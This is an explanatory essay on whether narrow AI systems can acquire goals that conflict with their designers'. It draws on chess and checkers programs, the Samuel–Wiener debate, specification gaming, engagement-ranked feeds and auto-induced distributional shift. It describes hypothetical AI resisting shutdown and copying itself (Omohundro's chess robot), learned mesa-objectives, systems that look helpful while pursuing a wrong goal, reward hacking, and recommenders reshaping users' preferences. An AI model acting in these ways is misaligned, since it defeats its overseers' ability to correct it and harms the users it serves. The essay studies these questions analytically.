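# Could narrow computational systems form goals that conflict with their designers' intentions?

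## What would count as a narrow system having a goal of its own?

Narrow artificial intelligence is software built for one kind of task, such as playing chess, finding tumours on scans or reading handwritten postcodes. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it, have argued for nearly two decades about whether such software can have aims, though most people think of it as a tool and expect it to have none. They doubt that it is only a tool because engineers now set up a training process that produces most of its behaviour, instead of writing that behaviour by hand. Sceptics answer that a machine that only calculates and repeats steps cannot want anything, so it cannot want something its makers don't. Their opponents reply that training can give a system a goal that nobody wrote into it.

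"Narrow" and "goal" each have several meanings, and the two sides often use different ones. A board-game program is a good example for distinguishing them because few programs are narrower, and because philosophers and computer scientists have argued about this example since the 1970s.

### The board-game program

Chess programs have had the same basic design since the early days of computing. As Plaat explains in *Learning to Play* (2026), a search function looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and an evaluation function scores how good a position is. Alan Turing proposed this design in a 1952 paper, and Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, still used it. People wrote the evaluation functions of those programs, with advice from grandmasters.

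DeepMind's program AlphaZero kept the search and replaced the handwritten evaluation with a neural network. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and a number, v, that estimates how the game will end. The search simulates continuations, concentrating on the moves the network rates highly, and chooses a move based on the results.

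A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers, its parameters. AlphaZero's parameters started out random, and so did its play. The program played both sides of each game, and the rules supplied a score z at the end: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. A standard procedure called gradient descent then worked out, for every parameter, which way a tiny change would reduce the network's error, and made the change. The error had this form:

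l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term grows when the predicted result v differs from the actual result z. The second grows when the network's move probabilities p differ from the probabilities π that the search found by looking ahead, and the last keeps the parameters θ from becoming too large. Silver and colleagues repeated the correction 700,000 times, using 4,096 positions each time. After four hours of training, AlphaZero was outplaying Stockfish, a champion chess program of the older type. The fully trained version lost no games in a 100-game match.

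AlphaZero was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and is scored on the results. Nobody told it which moves were right, whereas a network that sorts photographs usually learns from examples that people have already labeled with the right answer.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) point out that once training stops, a system's actions depend on the parameters training produced and no longer on the objective its designers used. Nearly every worry about unintended goals starts from the possibility that those parameters lead the system to pursue something other than that objective.

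### Narrow in what respect?

A system can be narrow in the domain it acts in, the objective it is trained on, or the use people make of it. AlphaZero's chess network is narrow in all three ways. It takes in chess positions and outputs moves, it is trained on the results of games, and people use it to play chess. Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm for chess, shogi and Go, but they trained a separate network for each game, so each network was still narrow.

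A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, is narrow in its objective but not in its domain or its uses. In the first phase of training, its objective is to predict the next piece of text. That text covers everything people write about, and people use the resulting model for tasks as different as translation, programming and advice about divorce.

A language model that a delivery firm uses only to answer questions about parcels still contains what it learned from all the other text it was trained on. The term "narrow system" is best kept for a system whose inputs, outputs and training all belong to one task, which includes the chess network but excludes the parcel assistant.

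### From thermostats to represented goals

In a weak sense, a system's goal is an outcome that its behaviour reliably brings about. A thermostat set to 20 degrees has a goal in this sense because it brings the room back to 20 degrees after someone opens a window. AlphaZero has one too, since its play reliably ends in wins. This definition doesn't depend on what goes on inside the system.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett based an account of belief and desire on cases like these. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asked how someone playing against a chess computer might predict its next move. The opponent could trace the machine's electrical states (the physical stance) or follow the instructions in its program (the design stance), but neither is practical with a good chess computer. The opponent does better to assume that the machine will make the most rational move, given the aim of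 checkmate and the information it has. Dennett called this the intentional stance. It is a method of prediction, justified by its success, and does not require claiming that the computer really has desires.

One objection to the intentional stance is that it works on anything. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, considered the lectern in his lecture room. If we ascribe to it a desire to stay at the centre of the civilised world and a belief that it is already there, its behaviour fits perfectly. He answered that this ascription gives us no predictive power we lacked before, whereas treating a chess computer this way does. He also argued that a simple thermostat has no concept of heat, because the same mechanism, wired to other equipment, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. On his account, a device's internal states come to be about heat, or about a particular room,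 only as it gains more ways of sensing and acting. By that standard, a chess network is closer to the thermostat than its playing strength suggests, because its inputs encode squares and pieces, and nothing in them links checkmate to a human opponent.

A represented goal, which is a stronger notion, is an outcome that a system encodes and uses to choose among actions. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) distinguish such a goal from a habit by its ability to combine with new knowledge about the world. Psychologists test for this by letting a rat learn its way to water in a maze and then moving the water. If the rat soon stops running to the old spot, they take that as evidence of a goal. If it keeps running there, they attribute the behavior to habit.

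AlphaZero's search, which people wrote, pursues a goal, but its trained network works more like habit. Suppose someone changed the rules so that delivering checkmate loses the game, without retraining the network. Wherever the search reached a checkmate, it would count it as a loss and avoid it. Earlier in the game, the search would depend on the network's estimates, which were shaped by the old rules, so the program would keep heading for positions that used to be winning.

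Hubinger and colleagues judge whether a system has a goal of its own by how it works internally. They distinguish a system's purpose, which is what a designer or training process has optimised it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimises for, if anything. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a person searched for a shape that would do so, but the cap itself does no searching, and networks that classify images generally don't either. AlphaZero does search, because its programmers built a search into it. Hubinger and colleagues worry about a network that learns to search in this way without anyone having built the search in, which they call a learned optimiser, or mesa-optimiser.

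It is hard to tell from a system's behavior which goal it has. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One difficulty is deciding how specifically to describe a goal, such as whether a tennis player is trying to win the match or to win it by a certain margin. Another arises when every choice leads to the same outcome. They imagine a mouse in a maze with a black hole that captures it whichever way it walks, so wandering at random looks the same as perfect pursuit of the hole. Chess has both problems. If every available move allows mate, the player's choice does not reveal their goal, and a long run of wins does not show whether a program aims to win or, say, to finish with more pieces than its opponent.

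Their conclusion seems stronger than these examples support. If two candidate goals recommend different moves in some position, someone can set up that position and see which move the system makes, though no finite number of positions will distinguish every pair of goals. Still, the examples do show that ordinary success is weak evidence of which goal a system has. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds a reason to expect this problem to grow with capability: a system with the wrong internal objective may look competent and helpful as long as good behaviour happens to serve that objective.

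### Three grades of conflict

The designers' intention is what the makers wanted the system to do. What they wrote down or rewarded may differ from it, and what the system learned may differ from both. That gives three grades of conflict:

1. The system does what its designers wrote, which is not what they meant.
2. The system has learned a different goal from the one its designers wrote, and pursues it.
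3. The system acts to stop its designers from correcting it.

Grade 1 needs nothing more exotic than a badly chosen score. With +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, a certain draw is worth exactly as much as an even gamble between winning and losing. Suppose a team wants a solid, careful player and borrows the points system of a football league: 3 for a win, 1 for a draw, 0 for a loss. The gamble is now worth 1.5 and the draw only 1, so training will favour a program that throws away safe draws to chase wins. The team asked for that without noticing. (Had they chosen 3, 1 and −1, nothing would have changed. As Abel and Ho explain, such numbers have meaning only through the preferences they express, and stretching or shifting the whole scale leaves the preferences alone.)

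Some goals cannot be expressed through rewards that depend only on the current state, the usual kind in reinforcement learning. Abel and Ho report a theorem that in any finite environment of the standard type, there is some way of dividing behaviours into acceptable and unacceptable that no such reward can express. For example, a chess coach might want a practice opponent that is either aggressive with both colours or cautious with both, and might not mind which. If aggressive and cautious play earn Wa and Wc with White, and Ba and Bc with Black, the coach needs Wa + Ba and Wc + Bc each to be higher than both Wa + Bc and Wc + Ba. This is impossible because the two consistent totals add up to the same sum as the two inconsistent ones. Scoring games in pairs would solve the coach's problem but make the objective more complicated.

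At grade 2, the written score may be perfectly good. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that earns reward for reaching a door, in mazes where every door happens to be red, so that reaching doors and reaching red things score the same. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate expertly to the red objects. Similarly, a chess program trained only on positions in which the side with more pieces always goes on to win could learn the goal of keeping more pieces. In a position that calls for a sacrifice, it would lose by defending its pieces, and the skill of that defense would distinguish the loss from an ordinary blunder. AlphaZero's own training probably guards against this error, since a version that hoarded pieces would keep losing in lines of play where hoarding was a mistake.

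A forum post, *Chess bots do not have goals*, uses the same ambiguity to argue that chess programs are not a cause for concern. Many different goals look like "trying to win" when the only options are legal chess moves, but very few of them would still look like that in the wider world. Training on chess cannot select those few, and any network capacity used to model the wider world would be wasted. The argument is convincing for programs like AlphaZero. One commenter agrees, but says the concern was always about systems whose training is not confined to a narrow domain.

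The best-known illustration of grade 3 is a chess-playing robot. Omohundro (2008) argued that such a robot, built without special precautions, would resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources with no regard for anyone's safety. The reasoning, which Omohundro (2016) summarized in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, is that a robot whose goal is to play good chess plays none while it is off, so it should try to stay on. The robot's goal is the one its makers intended, so grade 3 can occur even when nothing has gone wrong at grade 1 or grade 2. It is more serious than the other two because it removes the remedy for them, which is to notice the fault and retrain the system or switch it off.

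*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only relative to the space of moves its designers gave it to search, so it makes no sense to think that more computing power would lead it to look for solutions outside that space. This is correct for AlphaZero, which has no legal move that keeps the electricity on. Omohundro's robot is different because it can act beyond the board, but it would also need strategic awareness, meaning some internal picture of itself, its off switch and the people who might use it. The post itself raises the question of algorithms with a wider search space. For these, the dispute is about what a system can represent and do, and whether it plays chess matters little.

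People who talk about machines turning on their makers usually have grade 3 in mind. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) describes popular tales of AI that develops a will to survive, seizes resources and manipulates people. In the blog post *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a computer scientist reviewing the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does not doubt that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could do so, but questions whether we should reason about AI as though it had preferences. That is a fair question about grade 3 and, to a lesser extent, grade 2. It has no bearing on the program with the football league's points, which throws away its draws whether or not we describe it as having preferences.

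## Can a machine that only calculates and repeats do what its makers did not intend?

The doubt that a calculating machine could do anything its makers did not intend is older than the electronic computer. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published a translation of an article on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, and added long notes of her own. In the last note she wrote that the Engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. She understood this kind of calculation well, since the same note sets out how the Engine could compute the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence used in mathematics, by repeating one group of steps.

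In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) answered two versions of her remark. The first is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing doubted that people could pass that test, since work that looks original may have developed from something a teacher taught. The second is that a machine can never take us by surprise. He thought this was plainly false, because machines often surprised him, usually when he had been hasty in working out what they would do. He attributed the belief that machines cannot surprise us to the assumption that a mind which knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. A person can know the rules of chess, for example, without knowing whether White can force a win.

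Surprise of this sort means little, since the result of a long multiplication can surprise us too. Turing's remarks on learning, later in the same paper, are more relevant to unintended behaviour. He suggested building a simple "child" machine and teaching it, partly by reward and punishment, and he expected that its teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside it. Turing argued that a machine could change some of its own rules even if its rules fixed everything it would do, because only minor, provisional rules would change, while the rules for changing them would stay the same. By the end of the 1950s, people could debate a working program of this kind.

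### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, taught a computer to play checkers. He reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that the program could learn in 8 or 10 hours of machine time to play a better game than the person who wrote it.

The program looked ahead at least three moves, and further when captures were pending. It scored the positions it reached and worked backwards, assuming that the opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for the program. Suppose one move could lead to positions worth 5 or −2, and another to positions worth 1 or 2, depending on the opponent's reply. The opponent would answer the first move with the reply that leads to −2, so the program plays the second move, which guarantees at least 1.

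Samuel listed 38 features of a checkers position, of which the program used 16 at a time. To score a position, the program multiplied each feature by a weight and added up the results, together with a separate term for which side had more pieces. Samuel did not know the right weights, or even which features should count for a player and which against, so the program had to learn this by playing.

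For this he had the program play against itself as two opponents, Alpha and Beta. Beta kept the same weights for a whole game, while Alpha adjusted its weights after every move. If Alpha won, the program copied Alpha's weights to Beta. If Alpha lost about three times, the program treated Alpha's adjustments as unsuccessful and set its leading weight to zero.

Alpha learned without being told which moves were good. It compared the score it had given a position at its previous move with the score it now gave the current position by looking ahead. If the new score was higher, the features that had counted in the earlier position's favour should have had more weight, and those that had counted against it less. The program kept a running correlation for each feature, measuring how reliably it had matched the direction of these score differences, and used the correlations to set the weights. If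 one feature's correlation was at least n times another's, but less than n + 1 times, its weight became 2ⁿ times as large as the other's.

An invented example with two features, control of the centre and freedom to move, shows the effect. Both start with a weight of 8. After some games, centre control has a correlation of 0.6 and freedom to move has 0.2. The ratio is 3, so the weights must stand at 2³ to 1, which makes them 8 and 1. Suppose the program then has to choose between two moves that leave the piece count equal:

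| | Centre control | Freedom to move | Score with weights 8 and 8 | Score with weights 8 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 1 | 3 | 32 | 11 |
| Move B | 3 | 0 | 24 | 24 |

The program plays A before learning and B afterwards. The programmer supplied the two features, the rule for adjusting weights, and the rule for choosing the highest score, but not the weights of 8 and 1 or the preference for B. Those came from the games, although anyone with the record of play and enough patience could have worked them out by hand.

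The real program's results were much harder to foresee. During a test series of 28 games, the program discarded and replaced 29 features. At least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point, and two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed, so what had once counted in a player's favour now counted against them.

Samuel fixed the term for piece advantage himself instead of letting the program learn it, and called it, in effect, one of the instructions that defined the task. He explained that if the term's sign were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, trying to lose its pieces, and learning would only make it better at losing them. It made sense to fix the term because Alpha compared its scores with later scores from the same formula, and a formula that gave every position zero would have matched those later scores perfectly.

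### The 1960 exchange in *Science*

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics, rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. He argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", which could make them both effective and dangerous. His main evidence was learning programs that could beat their programmers at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training. He concluded that these programs "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of the people who made them.

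Wiener also argued that a machine may act so fast that people understand what it is doing too late, even if they are able to understand all of it. An off switch is then of little use, because the operator does not know when to press it. Wiener compared this operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he cannot sense the position of his body.

Wiener also argued that even a machine that does not learn can work against its owner's interests. If a bottle factory is programmed for maximum productivity, the owner may go bankrupt with an enormous stock of bottles that nobody will buy before finding out that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener expected a worse version in war. A machine that learned from war games would learn to win by their rules, and if those rules did not match what a country really wanted, it might win on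 points at the cost of national survival. Researchers now call this kind of failure specification gaming.

Wiener drew the same lesson from tales in which magic grants requests literally. In the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he cannot stop it. In W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, a man wishes for £200 on a magic talisman. An official from the factory where his son works then tells him that the machinery has killed the son and that the company is offering £200 as consolation. When we cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, Wiener wrote, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He had been saying so for a decade. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, an unpublished article he wrote for *The New York Times*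 in 1949 already warned that machines would do what we ask, which may not be what we ought to ask.

One of Wiener's tales doesn't fit, however. The genie whom the fisherman releases in the *Arabian Nights* has sworn to kill his rescuer, so he is hostile rather than literal-minded. Wiener also compared machines to clever Greek slaves who came to dominate their Roman masters, and claimed that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. Here he moved, without saying so, from machines that carry out a badly chosen purpose to machines with purposes of their own, a step that the bottle factory example does not support.

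Samuel published a refutation in *Science* that September. In its central passage, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he argued that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will. Apart from occasional malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that has not been put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary intentions derived from them by rules the programmer also supplied. Even a program that rewrote its own rules would first need instructions for rewriting them. Samuel argued that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either that magic exists or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

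Samuel's own program supports the point he cared about most. Every weight in it could be traced to a list of features, a learning rule and a fixed piece term, all of which he had written. No amount of practice could have made the program play to lose its pieces instead of keeping them.

But an intention can derive from the programmer's and still conflict with what the programmer wants. The order to keep making bottles derives from the instruction to maximise productivity, yet it bankrupts the person who gave that instruction. Samuel's own paper has another example, give-away checkers. A single wrong sign would produce a player whose growing skill worked against its maker, even though all its subsidiary intentions would derive from what he had typed. The claim that nothing comes out that was not put in is true only in the sense that what the programmer put in causes what comes out. To be reassuring,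 it would have to mean that the programmer foresaw or wanted the result, and he may have done neither.

Samuel's claim that we must choose between believing in magic and believing that the will is an illusion is a weaker argument. A person's intentions also have causes the person did not choose, such as genes, parents and schooling. Many philosophers hold that an intention can be fully caused and still belong to the person who acts on it, without believing in magic or thinking the will is an illusion. Whether or not they are right, tracing an intention to its source doesn't show whose interests it serves.

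Wiener returned to the objection in *God and Golem, Inc.*, whose preface is dated 1963. He conceded that, in one sense, Samuel had built all of the unexpected intelligence into his checkers program. But he argued that Samuel had not foreseen all of its new habits, because then he should have been able to beat it easily, and for a time he lost to it fairly consistently. This argument is nearly right, since someone who could foresee every move of an imperfect player could steer the game towards its mistakes.

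Wiener's conclusion about control is much harder to accept. Beating someone at checkers does not give a program control over anything else. Samuel could stop his program, change its settings or restore an earlier version whenever he liked. The program was also weaker than its reputation suggested. Wiener himself reported that Samuel could beat it again after a little practice. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* includes an account of the program's later games by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer. In 1962 it won a celebrated game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM presented as one of the country's foremost players. Schaeffer found that Nealey's record did not justify that description, and that the program had blundered badly before winning. Nealey won the rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966 the two players in the world championship match each played the program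 four times, and it lost all eight games.

Samuel and Wiener never settled their quarrel. *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962) described the field as "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Almost two decades later, after Wiener's death, Samuel (1981) drafted comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers and accused him of having developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. Samuel much preferred the earlier paper, in which Wiener had written that machines threaten us only with a material embodiment of "our own stupidities and shortcomings", not with an independent will. Samuel said that this conclusion was still valid, and it also fairly describes the bottle factory. The two men had little left to disagree about on machines that faithfully carry out a foolish instruction. When U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* asked Wiener about computers getting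 the upper hand, he had said that the danger was essentially "intellectual laziness".

Samuel's case also depended on a particular way of building programs. His 1959 paper contrasts it with what he called the neural-net approach, in which reward and punishment would train a randomly connected network. He expected that approach to lead to general-purpose learning machines, but thought practical devices were a long way off. Learning in his own program could only reweight and combine features he had supplied. He wanted the program to invent its own, but had found no satisfactory way to make it do so. AlphaZero uses the approach Samuel set aside, with a network that starts from random numbers and receives no list of features. Its programmers still supply the score and the learning rule, so his argument about derived intentions still applies, but they can no longer tell what the program is weighing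 by looking at a list they wrote.

### What repeated steps can amount to

The theory of computation shows that simple steps can do more than some people assume when they doubt that calculation and repetition could add up to a purpose. In 1936 Turing described an imaginary machine that reads one symbol at a time from a tape. Depending on the symbol and on which of a limited number of states the machine is in, it only writes a symbol, moves one place along the tape and enters a new state. Turing showed that one such machine can reproduce the behaviour of any other, given a description of that other machine on its tape, a property called universality. Together with the widely accepted thesis that these machines can carry out any procedure that can be stated as exact rules, universality implies that every computable process reduces to repeated simple steps.

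The phrase "it only calculates and repeats" describes both adding up a bill and planning, meaning working out and comparing the consequences of possible actions, so it does not separate weak processes from strong ones. Samuel's program planned by adding, comparing and repeating these steps one move further ahead. If what happens in a human brain is computable, which is a further and disputed assumption, the phrase describes human planning too.

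Universality does not determine whether a particular machine has a goal. The IBM 704 that ran Samuel's program could spend the next hour on engineering calculations with no change to its circuits. The aim of winning at checkers belonged to the program, not the hardware. Many trained networks are not universal machines in any case. A network that evaluates a chess position does a fixed amount of arithmetic and stops. Neither the universality of computers nor the fact that a network only does arithmetic settles whether that network has, or could have, a goal.

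The theory also ignores time, which matters a great deal in practice. Simple repeated steps could play perfect checkers by following every line of play to its end. Samuel estimated that this would mean exploring about 10⁴⁰ choices and would take 10²¹ centuries, even at three choices per billionth of a second. If his program could have looked far enough ahead, he remarked, it would have needed only to check whether it was still in the game. Since it could not, he gave it substitutes for winning, beginning with the number of pieces. Such substitutes can stop being good guides to winning. Wiener noticed that checkers machines were clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent, and he blamed their use of one strategy throughout the game. When the board is nearly empty, getting into position matters more than direct attack, so the old way of scoring no longer fits, even though the program still calculates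 it correctly.

### Serving a purpose and having one

Wiener's theory of what a machine's purpose might be came from gunnery. During the Second World War, he and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns at planes that were changing course. Wiener (1948) recalled in *Cybernetics* that they concluded any solution must depend on feedback, both in the apparatus and in the people operating the gun and flying the plane. Feedback means using the result of one action to correct the next. They asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether the nervous system ever showed the kind of oscillation that faulty feedback produces in machines. He told them about purpose tremor, in which a patient who reaches for something overshoots, corrects too far and overshoots again. McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, described how Wiener later compared the cerebellum, a part of the brain that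 helps control movement, with the controls that stop a gun turret or a crane at a chosen position.

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defines behaviour as purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards a final state, such as reaching an object. A torpedo that steers towards its target meets this definition because signals from the target continually correct its course, while an ordinary clock does not because it runs without heading for any final state. The definition removed the mystery from purpose, which had seemed to require a future event to cause a present one, because it can be met by a torpedo that turns in response to the error it registers now.

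In *A Critique of Cybernetics*, the philosopher Hans Jonas (1953) objected that cyberneticists had confused serving a purpose with having one. The people who fire a torpedo want to sink a ship, and the torpedo serves that end. An animal looks for food because it will die without it, so need connects what it perceives to how it moves. The torpedo has no such need. Jonas argued that a machine exists whether it is running or idle, whereas an organism exists only as long as it keeps itself going and so has a stake in what happens.

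He was right that feedback alone is a very low standard. The float valve in a toilet cistern meets it. If someone turns a thermostat down from 20 degrees to 15, it will hold the room at 15 just as steadily, and nothing in the device registers the change as a loss. The 1943 definition captures a goal only in this weak sense.

But a machine can act against its makers' intentions without having a purpose in Jonas's sense. A torpedo that steers towards the sound of engines could miss its target and circle round until the loudest engines in range belong to the ship that fired it. It would then hit that ship, even though it has no stake in the outcome.

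His objection has more force against the claim that machines would protect themselves. If only a living thing can have a stake in continuing to exist, a machine has no reason of its own to resist being switched off. Omohundro's chess robot challenges that inference because its supposed reason for staying on doesn't depend on hunger, fear of death, or being alive, though the robot would need strategic awareness.

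Jonas's distinction also leaves out a case between the torpedo and the animal. Samuel's program encoded an outcome, having more pieces than the opponent, and compared possible moves by how well they led to it. That outcome was a represented goal, even though Samuel supplied it and the program needed it no more than a torpedo needs a ship. Samuel could have reversed the goal by changing one sign. The program represented only the 32 squares and the pieces on them, so it could not have represented the change or Samuel making it.

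## Can a system work against its designers without having a goal?

A system can work against its designers without a goal of its own by scoring well on a badly chosen objective, which is called specification gaming. Wiener's bottle factory was an imagined case, and researchers have since collected real ones. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) cites a database of more than 70 and notes that most of the clear cases come from games and other simplified environments.

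### From an intention to a score

Specification gaming starts with something the designers want, such as a system that wins a boat race. Training needs a number, so they choose a measure that normally goes with winning, such as points collected along the way. Training then repeatedly adjusts the system to raise the points. If some other behaviour earns more points than racing does, training will tend to produce it, because only the points affect the adjustments.

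This happened in 2016, Hadshar recounts, when OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The boat went round in a circle instead of racing to the finish, repeatedly crashing and catching fire, and earned the maximum points. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a lap takes two minutes and passes 40 targets worth 10 points each, for 200 points a minute. A small loop takes six seconds and passes three targets that reappear before the boat returns, for 300 points a minute. Training on points will favour the loop, and the fires make no difference unless somebody subtracts points for them.

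This can happen even with a system that only makes predictions. Hadshar also describes a healthcare screening system, in use in 2019, that had been trained to predict patients' costs. Less money is spent on Black patients' care because they have worse access to it, so the system rated them as less sick than White patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. "Gaming" is an odd word for this, since the system exploited no loophole. It could have predicted costs perfectly and still misjudged who was ill.

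The gap between a system's score and its designers' intentions can widen as the system improves, because a weak system may never find a way to score well without doing the intended task. Hadshar cites an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which more capable agents, trained on badly specified goals, departed further from what their designers intended, sometimes very suddenly. A measure stops being a good guide once people try hard to maximize it, a pattern economists call Goodhart's law.

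Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, add that a trained model almost never satisfies even the objective its designers wrote, because its size, data and training time are limited. This is standard statistics. They also make the much less certain claim that optimizing the written objective hard enough plausibly works against the designers' intention altogether, starting at a point nobody can locate in advance. They consider this the likely default for general-purpose AI but do not claim to have observed it. As of 2023, Hadshar knew of no case of specification gaming with catastrophic results.

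### Feeds ranked by engagement

Among real systems, this probably matters most in recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products each person sees. Social media companies earn advertising money by holding attention, so they want to keep users entertained. But *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out that this aim is too general to determine which post to show a particular person now. The companies use predictions of engagement instead. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

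Such a ranker is close to a narrow system in the sense used here. It takes in posts and records of behaviour, outputs predictions, and is trained on what people did next. It differs from a chess network in that its outputs change what millions of people read.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied which tweets Twitter's ranker selected. They recruited 806 users in February 2023 and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the ranker would have shown each person. They also gathered the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed (the chronological feed). Participants rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order. The differences below are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings varied within the chronological feed.

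| What participants rated | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

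Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. The feed therefore increased engagement even though people liked its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen without it. The comparison controls for the possibility that users see angry tweets because they follow angry accounts, since both feeds reflect the same choices about whom to follow. But it covers a single moment, and the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

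Whether the ranker was working against its designers depends on what they wanted. If they wanted people to stay longer, it worked as intended, and the conflict was between the company and its users. But if they were using engagement to infer what people value, so that they could show them that, the ranker did badly on politics. Engagement may not be the best proxy for the company's interests either. Milli and colleagues report that 18 experts at a workshop, who between them covered seven platforms, agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve user retention.

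Asking people what they want also causes problems. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by their answers, the resulting feed was less angry and less partisan. It became less partisan mainly by dropping tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A designer who hoped to reduce political hostility in general would again have got a different result from the one intended.

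A newer audit suggests that the ranking amplifies posts whose values differ from users' own. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter, in September and October 2024. They used a language model to label posts for 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and compared these with the values the users said they held. On a scale from −1 to 1, users' values had an average correlation of 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with those in posts the algorithm amplified. The mismatch was clearer for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

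Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values, but they also replied to things they disagreed with, and Democrats' replies were, on average, to posts that conflicted with their values. X weights a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, so an indignant reply may lead it to show the user more posts that provoke indignation. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only 961 actions by 149 people, and nobody has yet tested it by experiment.

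### Scoring better by changing people

A ranker that predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by making people easier to predict, and the score doesn't show which happened. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named the second route auto-induced distributional shift. The term means a change in a system's inputs that the system's own behaviour causes. Such a change can be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes collisions rarer.

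They tested when training would exploit it, beginning with a predictor that consisted of two adjustable numbers. These were its guesses at two random quantities, A and B, each averaging zero, and its score was the squared error. The intended solution was to guess zero for both. But if the guess for B went above 0.5, A would be exactly zero in the next round. Suppose both quantities otherwise have a variance of 1. Guessing zero for both then gives an average total squared error of 2 per round. Guessing just over 0.5 for B adds about 0.25 but removes the error on A, so the total falls to about 1.25.

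Ordinary gradient descent stayed with the intended solution because each correction reduced only the current round's error, and raising the guess for B increases that error. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many copies of a system learn side by side. At intervals, the procedure replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and makes random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Copies that guessed high for B had lower errors when the procedure compared them, so it made more copies of them. With large populations, the predictors often ended up guessing high, although nobody had changed the error measure.

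A second test checked whether making a system short-sighted would prevent this. In each round, a program chose either "defect", which raised its reward by half a point immediately but lowered it by a whole point in the next round, or "cooperate". Its training counted only the current reward, so it was supposed to defect. With population-based training, it often cooperated. With Q-learning, a standard method that estimates each action's value, it cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs, even without a population. Because the program usually repeated its last action, its estimate for cooperating came mostly from rounds that followed cooperation, which had higher rewards.

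Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose users became more interested in any topic it put at the top, and used the service more if they liked what they saw there. Population-based training improved the system's predictions faster, and also changed users' interests faster and further. This extra change appeared only in systems with more than 60% accuracy. Because the researchers wrote the influence on users into the simulation, the results are not evidence of how easily real people change, but they show that a different training method can make a system exploit such influence more.

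A proposed remedy was to move each learner between copies of the environment so that any sacrifice it made would benefit another learner. This mostly worked in the two simple tests but failed in the simulated recommender.

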